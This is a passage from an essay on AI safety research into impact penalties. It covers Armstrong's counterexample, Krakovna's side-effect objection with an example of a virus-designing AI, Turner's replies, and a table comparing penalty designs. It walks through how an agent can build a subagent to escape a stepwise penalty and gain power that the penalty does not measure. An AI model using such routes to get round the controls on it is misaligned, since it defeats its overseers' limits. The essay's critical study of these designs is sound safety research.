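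Armstrong's own counterexample covers cases where building the subagent is close to the best way to earn R, so progress on it would normally raise V_R. Suppose building it takes N turns. The agent starts by writing the subagent's program. If the subagent is finished in N turns, the program has it restrain the agent for one turn and then pursue R. If the subagent is finished in N + 1 turns, it pursues R at once.

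Suppose N is 10 and the subagent needs three turns to earn the reward. If the agent keeps building, the subagent is ready after 10 turns, loses one turn, and earns the reward after 14. If the agent pauses for a turn, the subagent is ready after 11 turns and also earns the reward after 14. The value is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.488, either way, so continuing to build incurs no penalty. The agent never pauses, and it faces the same comparison every turn. Delaying the reward from turn 13 to turn 14 lowers its value by 0.026 but avoids ten penalties totalling about 8.4λ. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and the stepwise penalty disappears.

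The exact tie makes doing nothing one of the best actions, so the denominator is zero and Turner's rule for that case makes the agent do nothing. But Armstrong assumed only that building is close to optimal, so some other action could earn slightly more R. The denominator would then be positive and the rule would not apply, while the numerator for building can still be zero.

Turner conceded that none of the repairs had fixed the problem, which was some evidence that it was harder than the earlier ones. But critics had repeatedly called some flaw fatal to attainable utility, and each had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Turner expected the same here and suspected that the cause was how the equation measures inaction. Armstrong replied that the problem was more general, since an agent can always restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and later thought it somewhat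 more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution. The corridor example supports Armstrong's view, because the subagent there exploits the difference between what an agent can do and what it does, and measuring inaction differently would not remove that difference.

### Side effects

Krakovna's main objection, which did not concern subagents, was that random auxiliary rewards probably overlap with what people want, but the agent's own reward is usually a poor guide to it. That is why the designer needed a penalty. The final equation also ignores losses, so an agent that smashes a vase irrelevant to its task incurs no penalty. Krakovna concluded that the measure cannot prevent side effects even in principle.

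She gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it lets one escape by accident, the resulting pandemic might kill everyone without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The AI would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic.

Turner accepted that the equation would do badly in worlds built to test for side effects, but had designed it for a different danger. Turner conjectured that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an agent a reason to seek power. On this view, a very intelligent system would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them got it into trouble. Krakovna wasn't convinced, arguing that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world, and that a capable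 AI could set one off fairly easily.

Krakovna's argument is stronger, at least about the equation. Even if the conjecture is true, it supports penalising power in general, and the virus example shows that ability at one task can be very different from general power. The evidence for the older penalty doesn't carry over either. Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary goal had been enough in much larger worlds, and that the agent sometimes did better at its task than one without a penalty, but those experiments used auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. Turner eventually agreed that the preliminary equations didn't work as well as hoped, but remained slightly more optimistic about the approach for superintelligent agents.

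By September 2021 Turner had also lost confidence in impact penalties as a way to control very powerful AI. Even if a designer found a safe weight for the penalty, competing companies would be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact.

The table shows where each design refers to the agent, and what a subagent can still do for it.

| Design | Auxiliary reward | Value function | Baseline | What a subagent can still do |
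|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | No reference if the listed facts leave out the AI | None, since it uses expected facts | Refers to the AI: it never switches on | Gain power without using it, or leave through an exempt message |
| World-state rewards, scored by attainability | No reference if the states leave out the agent | Refers to the agent: what it could bring about | Refers to the agent's inaction, unless the designer uses the starting state | Gain power that the agent cannot direct |
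| World-state rewards, scored by expected outcome | No reference if the states leave out the agent | None | Refers to the AI if the comparison is with its never switching on | The same as for twenty billion questions |
| Turner's own-reward penalty | The task reward, which may pay for anyone's success | Refers to the agent: how well it could do its task | Refers to the agent: one step of inaction | Do the task without raising the agent's measured ability |
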